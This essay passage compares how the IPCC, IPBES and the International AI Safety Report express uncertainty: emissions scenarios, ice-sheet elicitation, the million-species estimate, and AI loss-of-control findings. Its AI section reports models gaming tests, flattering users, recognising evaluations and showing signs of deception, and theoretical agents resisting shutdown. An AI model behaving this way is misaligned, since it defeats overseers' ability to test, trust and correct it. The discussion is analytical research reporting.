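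The growing certainty still reflects a great deal of new evidence. The warming had already begun, so with each assessment the IPCC could test earlier explanations against another few years of measurements, an advantage that judgements about future disasters lack.

### The scenarios that came without probabilities

To project future warming, scientists need to know how much greenhouse gas people will emit. In 2000 the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* set out 40 scenarios of emissions up to 2100, which modellers had built around four stories about population, economic growth and technology. The report assigned no probability to any of them and warned readers against constructing a "best-estimate" scenario from the set.

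The IPCC's scenario developers argued that emissions depend on social and economic developments that nobody can forecast a century ahead. *Scenarios*, a section of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, makes the point more broadly: probabilities "cannot be rigorously assigned" to the assumptions behind such futures. The assessment therefore projected 1.4–5.8°C of warming between 1990 and 2100 without indicating which part of the range was more likely. The top of the previous range had been 3.5°C, so readers wanted to know how seriously to take the higher figure.

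Schneider, who had co-written the guidance on uncertainty, objected in *Nature* in May 2001. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001), he argued that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. He feared that without probabilities, users would pick whichever scenario suited them or treat all of them as equally likely. The probabilities implied by equal weights depend on how many scenarios of each kind the modellers happened to write. Thirteen of the 40 explored variations in energy technology, so a user who weighted every scenario equally would assign that group a probability of 32.5% without any evidence for it.

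Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to create the scenarios, replied in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. In their view, scientists could get probabilities from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but they had neither for social change. An expert's guess about the world economy in 2090 would look as reliable as a measurement if stated as a percentage.

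Other researchers calculated probabilities anyway. The IPCC (2007), in its account of the dispute, reports one estimate with 90% limits of 1.1–4.5°C and another with limits of 1.7–4.9°C. Both put 5.8°C outside the 90% range, which is useful to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall. But the two ranges differ, and the 2001 assessment's writing team had agreed unanimously that no method for assigning probabilities over a century was accepted widely enough to survive review.

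Nakicenovic later joined a broader argument that governments should not have to wait for agreed probabilities. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) described climate policy as a case of deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities to feed into it, or how to value the outcomes. They suggested starting with a policy and identifying the futures in which it would fail. An analyst can then work out how probable those futures would have to be for a different policy to be better.

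The IPCC has mostly settled for conditional probabilities. It gives a likely range of warming for each emissions scenario but no probability for the scenario itself. That is defensible, because governments can respond to a report by changing their policies, which changes how likely each scenario is. The same would be true of a forecast of AI catastrophe. But Schneider was right that readers would supply their own probabilities. Many researchers and journalists came to treat the highest emissions scenario as "business as usual". In 2021 the IPCC noted that the literature now considered such high emissions unlikely, but it still assigned no probabilities of its own to the scenarios.

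### The missing ice in the sea-level range

The IPCC also held back from stating probabilities for ice sheets, and human choices do not explain why. The West Antarctic ice sheet rests largely on ground below sea level, and if it began to collapse, it could raise the oceans by several metres over centuries. In 2001, however, Albritton and colleagues did give a probability. They reported wide agreement that a substantial rise from this source was "very unlikely" during the 21st century, which on their scale meant a 1–10% chance.

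Satellites then showed glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up in ways that existing models could not reproduce. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2007 projected a sea-level rise of 0.18–0.59 metres by the 2090s but left out any future rapid changes in the flow of ice. The panel explained that it understood these processes too poorly to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound for the total rise. The top of the 2001 range had been 0.88 metres, so someone comparing only the two ranges could conclude that the danger had shrunk, when the panel had become less sure of it.

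Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist, and Willy Aspinall, a risk specialist, tried to fill the gap with expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining experts' probabilities. In their version, experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, giving a range for each. The organisers check how often the ranges contain the true answer and how narrow they are, then give more weight to the ice estimates of the experts who did well.

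Bamber and Aspinall published their first results in 2013, in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets*. The experts' pooled median estimate was a rise of 29 centimetres from the ice sheets by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 centimetres. The IPCC did not adopt these probabilities in its assessment that year. It gave a likely range for sea level rise that reached 98 centimetres under the highest emissions, and judged the evidence insufficient to assign probabilities to any rise above that range.

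With a larger team, the two repeated the exercise with 22 experts and published the results in 2019. For a world that warms by 5°C, the median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise rose to 51 centimetres, and the estimate with a 5% chance of being exceeded rose to 178 centimetres. When the team added the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers elsewhere, the total with a 5% chance of being exceeded was more than two metres.

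This time the IPCC used the elicitation, along with a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, to produce an extra set of sea-level projections for its 2021 assessment. It labelled these projections "low confidence" and kept them separate from the main likely range, which was 0.63–1.01 metres by 2100 for very high emissions. In the summary, it warned that under those emissions it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets.

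A coastal engineer can do more with that sentence than with the 2007 range, because it gives a height to plan for. It does not give the chance of reaching that height, although the experts in the elicitation had provided one. The IPCC had some reason to hold back, because experts who answer test questions well show that they know the limits of their own knowledge, but their whole field can still share a mistaken idea about how ice breaks. The summary could still have printed the experts' 5% as the result of a named survey, without endorsing it as the IPCC's own judgement.

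### How readers understand the words

Even when authors give a likelihood, readers may understand a different one. The psychologist David Budescu tested this with Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por in an experiment published in 2009. They asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the 2007 assessment and state what probability each conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others read versions with the numbers printed beside the words.

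Readers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one, even when they had the table. Their interpretations also varied with what they already believed about climate change. Printing the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning and to one another.

In 2014 Budescu and his colleagues published a much larger test, with 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. People's answers again leaned towards 50% throughout, and printing the numbers again helped. The volunteers were members of the public reading isolated sentences, so an official who works with IPCC reports every day may do better. But the summaries also reach ministers and journalists, who are unlikely to have memorised the scale.

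The InterAcademy Council drew on the 2009 experiment when it advised the IPCC to print numbers as well as words. The IPCC still mostly puts the numbers in a footnote, much like the table that failed to help Budescu's readers. Misreading the words matters most for rare disasters. If a panel calls a catastrophe "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 10%, many readers will think the chance is considerably higher. The severity of the outcome may also affect how they interpret the phrase, according to research that Mastrandrea and colleagues cite.

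### Do panels understate extremes?

The historian Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues, including Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer, argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and scepticism, and expect more criticism for a false alarm than for a warning that turns out too mild. Brysse and colleagues compared earlier projections with what had happened since, and found several that were too low or left out a dangerous process. The 2007 sea-level range was one of their main examples.

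The way assessment teams work could add to this caution. According to the InterAcademy Council, groups that reach a consensus informally often give less weight to extreme outcomes than experts do in a formal elicitation. Lempert and colleagues cite an analysis of climate sensitivity that found a much wider range than the IPCC's. When the IPCC drew up its emissions scenarios in 2000, it deliberately excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios.

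Luke Kemp and colleagues took the argument further in *Climate Endgame* (2022). They wrote that researchers had barely studied how climate change could lead to societal collapse or even human extinction, and that IPCC reports paid too little attention to warming of 3°C or more, given how likely it was. They wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied the same year that researchers were overstating some risks by relying so heavily on implausibly high emissions scenarios. The claims about Himalayan glaciers and African harvests were also too dramatic, and the 2007 summary on impacts emphasised harm more than the chapters it summarised. Projections of average warming have not been consistently too low either. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007 and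 found that 10 matched the warming that followed. The number rose to 14 after they corrected for emissions and other influences that differed from the modellers' assumptions.

The charge that the IPCC understates risk is therefore strongest for processes that models represent badly, such as collapsing ice, because a team that leaves out what it cannot calculate will produce a range that is too low. The charge is weaker for global temperature, where projections have been accurate, and it is wrong for some claims about local impacts, where authors accepted alarming figures from poor sources.

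Mastrandrea and colleagues knew that discussion can lead a group to settle on too narrow a range. They suggest, but do not require, that each author write down a personal estimate before the discussion starts and that teams consider formal elicitation "when appropriate".

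## IPBES, from 2012: confidence ratings without probabilities, and one famous number

Governments founded IPBES in Panama City in April 2012 and modeled it on the IPCC and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a review of the world's ecosystems that ran from 2001 to 2005. IPBES authors must rate their confidence in every key finding, but they may leave out probabilities. Their best-known finding is nevertheless a number, the million species that face extinction.

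### What IPBES took from the IPCC and what it changed

IPBES (2018), a guide for assessment authors, describes a structure much like the IPCC's. A Plenary of member governments decides which assessments to carry out, accepts the chapters and approves each summary line by line. Anyone with an interest may suggest a topic, but the Plenary reviews the detailed outline paragraph by paragraph before the work starts.

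The IPCC's Bureau both manages the organisation and chooses the authors. At IPBES, the Bureau handles administration, while a separate Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which the Plenary elects for three years, oversees the science and selects the authors. Panel members who want to write for an assessment must resign first.

The Expert Panel aims to take 80% of authors from government nominations and 20% from nominations by other organisations. This gives governments a strong influence over who writes, though they cannot insist on a particular nominee. If a team lacks some expertise, its leaders can look for more people, who are nominated retroactively. Authors are volunteers, and IPBES expects a lead author to spend about 15% of their working time on an assessment.

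IPBES also works in shorter cycles than the IPCC, which covers its whole subject in one long cycle. IPBES runs separate assessments of narrower topics, several at once. Between 2016 and 2019 it completed eight: one on pollinators, one on scenarios and models, one on land degradation, four on regions of the world and one on the whole planet. The global assessment took three years.

Another change is that authors must consider indigenous and local knowledge, which includes what communities have learned from living on land and managing it. IPBES's *The global assessment report on biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2019) was the first worldwide assessment to do this systematically. It found that 72% of the indicators that indigenous peoples and local communities had developed showed nature getting worse.

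Using several kinds of knowledge can make confidence harder to judge. For example, organic farming looks better to people who value wildlife on farmland than to people who would rather keep more land wild. IPBES lists such differences in outlook as a source of low confidence that nobody can quantify.

### The four boxes

Authors choose the confidence label for a finding by judging the quantity and quality of the evidence, and how far the data, the literature and the experts agree.

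| | Weak or limited evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Established but incomplete | Well established |
| **Low agreement** | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

The 2016 pollinator assessment rated it "well established" that wild bees on farmland become scarcer further from field margins and patches of natural habitat. It rated the decline of many wild bees and butterflies in north-west Europe and North America "established but incomplete". The claim that honeybees brought in by people had changed how pollinators visit native plants was "unresolved", meaning that several independent studies had reached different conclusions. A fourth label, "inconclusive", is for suggestions and speculation with little or no evidence.

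A government can learn from these labels whether studies are scarce or in conflict, which it cannot learn from the IPCC's "medium confidence". "Established but incomplete" means that evidence is limited, which more research of the same kind might fix. If a question is "unresolved", many studies already exist, and another one may not settle it.

IPBES weakens this advantage by advising authors to avoid both labels where they can and to reword findings to focus on what is known. This makes the summary easier to act on, but readers may learn less about where the experts disagree.

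Like the IPCC's confidence ratings, the labels are not probabilities. But authors may upgrade an especially solid "well established" finding to "virtually certain". That phrase also appears on IPBES's likelihood scale, where it means a probability above 99%, so readers could easily confuse the two meanings.

IPBES took that likelihood scale from the IPCC and made it optional. Authors may use it for a well-defined outcome when they have enough quantitative evidence, normally for findings they have already rated "well established". They start from "about as likely as not" and move towards the extremes only as far as the evidence supports. If they can estimate the probability more precisely, they should give the numbers, such as 90–95%, instead of a word.

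IPBES describes these probabilities as based on statistical analysis of observations, model results or both, combined with expert judgement. Read literally, that description excludes a probability based only on a survey of experts, which the IPCC's guidance would allow. IPBES tells authors not to leave out improbable but very damaging events for the sake of consensus, but without data or a model they would have to describe such events in words.

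The 2019 summary does contain a few likelihood words. For example, it describes governments as "likely" to miss most of the Aichi targets, a set of biodiversity goals for 2020. That outcome was well defined and less than two years away.

### How a million species came to face extinction

In May 2019, at a meeting in Paris, the member governments approved a summary stating that "around 1 million species already face extinction, many within decades", unless people reduce the pressures on nature. The key message gave neither a range nor a confidence rating for this figure.

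The calculation starts from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose assessors had by then individually examined nearly 100,000 species of animals and plants. They had classed more than 27,000 of these as threatened, meaning Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. The million is therefore mostly an extrapolation to species nobody has assessed, including millions nobody has named.

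Andy Purvis, a biologist at the Natural History Museum in London, worked on the estimate and set out the steps in *A million threatened species?*.

The total number of species came from a 2011 paper by Camilo Mora and colleagues. Biologists sort species into genera, genera into families, and so on up to phyla. In groups where they have found nearly all the species, the ratios between neighbouring levels are fairly regular. Mora's team applied this regularity to less explored groups and estimated that there are 8.1 million species of animals and plants. In a shorter note, *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'*, Purvis adds that other methods give totals from 3 million to over 100 million, and that most careful recent estimates fall between 5 and 20 million.

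The IPBES authors then separated insects from everything else. Across the groups that IUCN has assessed, about 25% of species are threatened on average. Insects seem to do better, although the evidence is thin: it covers dragonflies worldwide and bees, butterflies and some beetles in Europe. Estimates for insects ranged from 10% to 15%, and the authors used 10%. With 5.5 million insect species and 2.6 million others, the sum is

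0.10 × 5.5 million + 0.25 × 2.6 million = 0.55 million + 0.65 million = 1.2 million.

IPBES rounded this to 1 million because the inputs were too imprecise for anything finer. Purvis's account has two small errors that don't affect the rounded answer. He gives the second product as 625,000 when it is 650,000, and he describes 5.5 million as 75% of 8.1 million when it is 68%.

The next table shows what happens when one input changes. In the last three rows, insects keep their 68% share of the total.

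| Change | Threatened species |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 million |
| Insects are 75% of all species | 1.11 million |
| 5% of insects are threatened | 0.93 million |
| 15% of insects are threatened | 1.48 million |
| 24% of insects are threatened | 1.97 million |
| There are 2 million species in total | 0.30 million |
| There are 5 million species in total | 0.74 million |
| There are 20 million species in total | 2.96 million |

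The total number of species matters most, because the estimate rises in proportion to it. Even within the range Purvis considers reasonable, the number of threatened species could be from about 700,000 to 3 million. If no insects were threatened, the other groups would still contribute 650,000.

### Too high, too low or impossible to check

At first nobody outside IPBES could follow these steps, because it had released the summary without the chapters. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* complained that the press release cited no source for the figure except an unpublished report. Purvis conceded that the origin of the number "wasn't clear", and in June the Natural History Museum published his explanation. By then, according to Lees (2020), many opinion pieces had attacked the calculation and the authors' reputations.

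Some critics rejected any estimate that included undiscovered species. Purvis replied that such species certainly exist and that some of them must be threatened, so leaving them out would be less scientific than estimating their number. IPBES had assumed they were as likely to be threatened as named species. Purvis thinks their risk is higher, because undiscovered species tend to live in smaller areas, often in places that have already lost much of their habitat.

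The marine biologist Mark Costello made a more serious challenge in a letter to *Science* that July, which he summarised in Nord University's *There is a biodiversity crisis; exaggerating it is unhelpful and counterproductive*. Costello thinks there are probably about 2 million species, which would reduce the estimate to 300,000, below the lowest figure Purvis cites. Biologists have already described about 1.7 million species and add 10,000 to 15,000 a year, so if Costello is right, they will have described them all in 20 to 30 years. But he also told RNZ's *Species extinction* (2019) that many names may be duplicates, in which case the count of described species is too high.

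Costello also doubted that unassessed species are as threatened as assessed ones. Purvis had already answered this in June, explaining that IUCN assesses either whole groups or samples chosen to represent them, and that IUCN had endorsed the use of its data in the IPBES estimate. This is only a partial answer, because the Red List still covers some kinds of species far better than others.

Other researchers think the figure is too low. *A multi-taxon analysis of European Red Lists reveals major threats to biodiversity* (Hochkirch, Bilz and colleagues, 2023) examined 14,669 European species and found 24% of the invertebrates threatened. Using 24% instead of IPBES's 10% for insects, the researchers calculated 1.97 million threatened species worldwide, give or take 0.23 million. They note that IPBES had called the 10% a "tentative estimate".

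The rate they substituted is probably too high. The European invertebrates include freshwater molluscs, 59% of which are threatened, and funders' priorities determined which groups the assessors studied. About 16% of dragonflies, one of the few insect groups with a worldwide assessment, are threatened. Applying that rate to all insects would put the total number of threatened species at roughly 1.5 million.

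The word "threatened" also caused confusion. The BBC, as quoted by The Spectator Australia, reported a million species "at risk of imminent extinction". According to Purvis, a Vulnerable species, the least endangered of the three threatened classes, has at least a 10% chance of dying out within 100 years if conditions stay as they are. For a million threatened species, that implies at least 100,000 extinctions in a century. IPBES could have published this conditional forecast, but its key message gave the number of species at risk instead. *Biodiversity and species extinction*, a later reflection on the backlash by two of the assessment's authors, stresses that biodiversity has many meanings; a count of species captures only one of them.

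More than 130 governments had accepted an alarming number that could plausibly be about three times too high or three times too low. But the IPCC left the experts' 5% estimate for extreme sea-level rise out of its 2021 summary, even though it came from a formal procedure. The figure of one million was probably easier to accept because it starts from species that people have examined individually, and readers can repeat the multiplications that follow. Costello and Hochkirch's team disagreed with IPBES in opposite directions, and both could show which input they would change. A probability of human extinction caused by AI cannot be calculated this way, because there are no past cases to provide an equivalent of the 25%.

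### The assessments of 2024 to 2026

Governments approved two more IPBES summaries in Windhoek, Namibia, in December 2024. The first, the Nexus Assessment, covers the links between biodiversity, water, food and health. IISD's *IPBES assessments seek to inform action to combat biodiversity loss* explains that the second covers the underlying causes of biodiversity loss and how societies could change course. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024* called the session "unprecedentedly challenging", mainly because of long negotiations over the Nexus Assessment.

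IPBES approved its latest assessment, on business and biodiversity, in Manchester in February 2026. It was the first fast-track IPBES assessment, but governments approved its summary more than three years after they approved its scope. Its authors had to answer more than 6,000 review comments.

Delegates then spent five days on the text, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026). They disagreed about references to human rights, how much responsibility companies bear, and whether to break down environmentally harmful finance by sector. Future Earth's *IPBES 12th Plenary* puts the total of that finance in 2023 at $7.3 trillion, compared with $220 billion for conservation and restoration.

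IPBES now has 153 member states, but the US withdrawal has left a gap in its funding. The chair, David Obura, told delegates that they needed to raise another $2.5 million a year. The delegates commissioned no new assessments in Manchester, partly for lack of money. The Plenary will next meet in the second half of 2027. A second global assessment, which could revise the estimate of a million threatened species, is due in 2028.

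## The International AI Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to the attention of heads of government, several public figures called for an "IPCC for AI". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed one in September, and the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt did the same in the *Financial Times* in October. Supporters hoped that governments would agree on rules more easily if they first shared an account of what AI could do and what harm it might cause.

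Pouget and colleagues examined the idea in an August 2024 paper, which grew out of a July workshop of experts held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford University. They thought the IPCC's way of working could give findings political weight, but saw several reasons it would suit AI badly.

### Objections to copying the IPCC

If a panel working at the IPCC's pace had started an assessment when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it would finish between late 2027 and late 2029, long after companies had replaced the models it described. It would also miss much of the newest work if it accepted only peer-reviewed papers, because AI researchers often publish important results without waiting for a journal.

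Companies also hold much of the data a panel would need, including test results and figures on how people use the models. Climate scientists can take their own measurements, but researchers outside an AI company usually see only what it releases. Pouget and colleagues warn that competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest could affect what a company shares. They suggest that trusted intermediaries could collect the data, remove confidential details and pass on the rest.

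Rivalry between states is another obstacle, because governments see AI as a source of economic and strategic strength. They can disagree even about what a panel should study. A panel that studied only the dangers of advanced AI might frustrate countries such as China and France, which want to build up their own AI industries. A broader panel might worry the United Kingdom and the United States if they thought it diluted the discussion of risk.

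Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The UN would work with governments on a broad assessment over several years. Independent scientists would separately report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. The annual report would build on one that the UK had already started.

### The commission from Bletchley Park

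At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the UK commissioned a report on the "state of the science", with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. It chose Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, to lead the work. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. Its publication is mostly timed around international summits.

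| Publication | Date | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | Models that reason step by step, and the difficulty of monitoring them |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, Delhi |

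The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out six months after the summit, so the team worked at least ten times faster than the IPCC. This speed limited the report's coverage. In a closing note, Bengio (2024) acknowledged that the team had left out many important issues or covered them only briefly.

The team added the two updates because a yearly edition was too slow for some developments. The Wikipedia article *International AI Safety Report* describes the October update as covering new evidence of problems with monitoring and controlling AI. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) describes the November update as a guide to safeguards.

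### Who writes the report and who can change it

The UK government said that the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired the report's guiding principles, but the report's procedure differs greatly from the IPCC's in who decides the final text. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decides the scope, picks the writers and settles the final wording, and governments do not approve any of the text.

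For the 2026 edition, Bengio worked with a team of more than 30 people, including two lead writers and three chapter leads. Specialists outside the team commented on early drafts. The writers then combined the drafts and sent them to three sets of reviewers: an Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers used the comments where they thought it appropriate. The IPCC publishes its review comments and the replies to them, but the report's rules don't require this, so an outsider cannot easily trace how a sentence changed.

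Countries and international organisations each nominate one member of the Expert Advisory Panel. Some nominees are civil servants and others are professors. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution to the 2026 edition as "technical feedback only". If members disagree about a passage, the chair and the secretariat try to find wording that everyone can accept. If that fails, the chair decides. A member who still objects can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix. A single government therefore cannot keep a sentence out of the report, whereas Saudi Arabia was able to do so at the IPCC when Finland wanted the 2023 summary to name fossil fuels.

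Companies have become more involved in the report. For the interim report, Bengio excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the advisory panel, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony. He then invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition. By 2026 the reviewers included 18 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their staff can correct technical mistakes that an outsider would miss, but they are also commenting on descriptions of their own products. As a partial safeguard, the writers put an asterisk beside every reference that comes from an AI company and every preprint with at least half its authors employed by one.

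The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, houses the secretariat. In January 2025 the UK government said it would provide the secretariat until participating countries agreed on a permanent international home.

Pouget and colleagues had already considered three candidates and found drawbacks in each. The national AI safety institutes had expertise but represented only a few, mostly wealthy countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had experience producing annual technical reports, but China was unlikely to join on equal terms. The International Science Council, a global body of scientific organizations, had wider membership but less dependable funding. In February 2026 the secretariat was still in London.

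### An Irish dissent and an American absence

The interim report prints the objections of one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He found its tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He thought policymakers might then take the report less seriously. He also asked for more on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

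The text partly addresses Seoighe's objection that the overall impression is gloomy. Bengio wrote in the interim report that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and that societies and governments will decide how it turns out, though Seoighe knew this when he objected. The summary of the 2026 edition includes a paragraph on the benefits of AI in healthcare, research and education. The edition's table of contents does not list an appendix of differing views.

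The United States took a bigger step than Ireland. A Commerce Department official sat on the advisory panel in 2024, and in July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page still listed an American nominee, Abby Warren, from the same department. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February, lists government nominees from 29 nations, down from 30 on the earlier list, and the United States is the only one no longer included.

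Bengio confirmed at the time that US officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. They gave no public reason. They may have disliked the contents, or their refusal may have been part of the administration's general retreat from international bodies, which had led it to order officials out of the IPCC a month before.

The decision had no visible effect on the text, because the rules gave no government a veto. It may have reduced the report's influence. The UK says part of the panel members' role is to promote the findings in their own countries, and most of the companies that build the leading models are based in the United States. Researchers at American universities still helped write and review the edition.

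### Loss of control in the interim report

The interim report's glossary defines an AI risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Bengio only outlined the severity of loss of control and gave no probability for it. He reported broad agreement that the AI systems of 2024 posed "no significant loss of control risk" because they were not capable enough. Experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was improbable but severe enough to deserve attention.

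The interim report has no table like the IPCC's, which assigns a range of probabilities to each likelihood term. It reports that some experts consider loss of control a "low-likelihood" risk, which one reader could take to mean a 5% chance and another a one-in-a-million chance.

Bengio said the disagreement was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for estimating how likely a loss of control was, and little research had tried to. He said expert opinion could offer some guidance in the meantime, but insisted that it could not replace research. He noted that several hundred AI researchers had signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control.

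One sentence in the summary explains more of the disagreement by attributing different views of the major risks to different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what steps society will take and how well those steps will work. Two experts could therefore agree completely about what an unregulated, highly capable system would do and still give very different overall probabilities because one expects governments to step in. The hydrologists had the same problem with the town council's vote.

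The technical arguments start from behaviour that researchers have observed. AI models sometimes earn a high score in a way their developers did not intend. Chatbots, for example, learn to agree with users because users reward agreement. A more capable system can find more of these shortcuts. Researchers have also used mathematics to study idealised agents that pursue a goal and plan well. They found that many of these agents would gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal.

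Bengio also set out the weaknesses of this case. Most of the mathematics assumes that an agent's goal is chosen at random, but developers can influence which goals a model learns. Better training methods had made some of the newer and more capable models easier to control than older ones. Some researchers saw little progress towards the kind of AI that others feared.

An irreversible loss of control would not necessarily be a catastrophe. Computer viruses have spread so widely that no one could recall them, yet they have not brought down the internet. The probability of losing control over some AI system would therefore be higher than the probability of a disaster, perhaps much higher.

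### How the wording changed by 2026

The first full edition, in January 2025, kept the three groups of experts but added a rough time limit to their disagreement, the "next several years". It also reported that the middle group saw a modest likelihood instead of a low one. Modest sounds higher than low, but without numbers nobody can tell whether any expert had changed their estimate.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". They write in the summary that current systems are not capable of this but are improving in relevant ways, for example at working on their own. The equivalent paragraph of the interim summary ended with experts' disagreement about how plausible such scenarios are, but this one ends with a new problem. Dangerous abilities could go unnoticed because models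 exploit loopholes in tests and more often recognise when someone is testing them.

In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio explained the change by saying that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", but that leading models had now begun to show signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation. By his own account, the evidence for such behaviour in realistic settings had been weak in 2024.

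This makes the reassurance about current systems harder to accept without question. It depends largely on tests, and Bengio and colleagues themselves write that tests can rarely show with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. They may still be right, since a system that struggled with long tasks in 2025 was unlikely to escape human control for long. But they used only evidence published before December 2025, and companies have released more capable models since then.

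The International AI Safety Report kept the same basic judgement on loss of control through three editions, although the evidence changed a great deal. It says that AI cannot yet cause a loss of control and that experts disagree about the future. If the report had included even a rough probability range, readers could see whether the new evidence had raised the estimate.

### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

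The wording on biological weapons changed more than the wording on loss of control. In May 2024 Bengio found "no strong evidence" that existing AI could help people make such weapons. The few available studies did not clearly show that a model helped more than an internet search. He added that researchers had hardly assessed large-scale future threats, and that they were hard to rule out.

The January 2025 edition described experiments in which a model sometimes wrote better plans for producing a biological weapon than experts with internet access did. One company had raised its rating of the danger from low to medium. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI could supply expert-level laboratory instructions, and that companies' tests could no longer rule out that it would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

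The 2024 report found that nobody had shown the danger to be real, while the 2026 report found that companies could no longer rule it out. Both findings can be true of the same small probability, though the second sounds much more alarming. The evidence had become stronger because models did better in laboratory tests, but a novice needs more than a good written protocol. Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to judge how far the need for materials and equipment would hold an attacker back.

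By 2026, the evidence on AI and cyberattacks included real-world use as well as laboratory tests. In the interim report, Bengio found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations. The same tools can help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities, and Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

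The International AI Safety Report can therefore treat AI-assisted hacking as something that happens, and assess how common and harmful it is. Neither edition's summary estimates how likely such an attack is to become a catastrophe.

*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, states that AI could complete some programming tasks that take a person several hours. The report's own list of key developments puts the figure at about half an hour. The figures reflect different success rates on the same kind of test. The best systems succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 25 to 30 minutes. Readers would get very different ideas of how close AI was to working alone, depending on which figure they saw.

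### The forecasts that the 2026 edition does include

Bengio wrote in his foreword to the 2026 edition that it would contain more specific scenarios and forecasts than earlier editions. The writers worked with the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probability estimates from experts and experienced forecasters. Most of the results are in a chapter on what AI may be able to do by 2030.

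| Subject | Forecast or projection | How the writers qualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems | 50% chance that AI solves 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | Experts disagree on whether the skill will carry over to other fields |
| Six years of AI progress packed into two | 20% according to AI forecasting experts, 8% according to skilled general forecasters | A pilot study; the evidence on AI speeding up research is mixed |
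| Length of programming task AI can do | Several hours by 2027, several days by 2030 | Only if the past trend continues; the test tasks are tidier than real work |
| Share of US electricity used for AI | 7.4% by the end of 2030 | The median of a survey |
| Self-driving vehicles | Still in limited use in 2030 | Depends on regulation, infrastructure and public acceptance |

Readers can check the projection for programming tasks, which extrapolates a past trend. The length of tasks that AI systems could complete with 80% success had doubled about every seven months. If that rate continues from 30 minutes at the end of 2025, the length will reach about five hours by the end of 2027 and 58 hours, or roughly seven working days, by the end of 2029.

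Bengio and colleagues write in their key points that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but in the main text they put the growth at roughly 3,000-fold if the present trend continues. The trend is a fivefold increase each year, which gives 125-fold growth after three years and 3,125-fold after five. The two figures may therefore have different starting dates, but they do not explain the difference.

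The mathematics forecast was much too cautious, and AI overtook it within months. This is a reason to treat the other forecasts with care, and perhaps to suspect that they are too cautious as well. An advantage of publishing numerical forecasts is that readers can later see whether they were wrong and in which direction.

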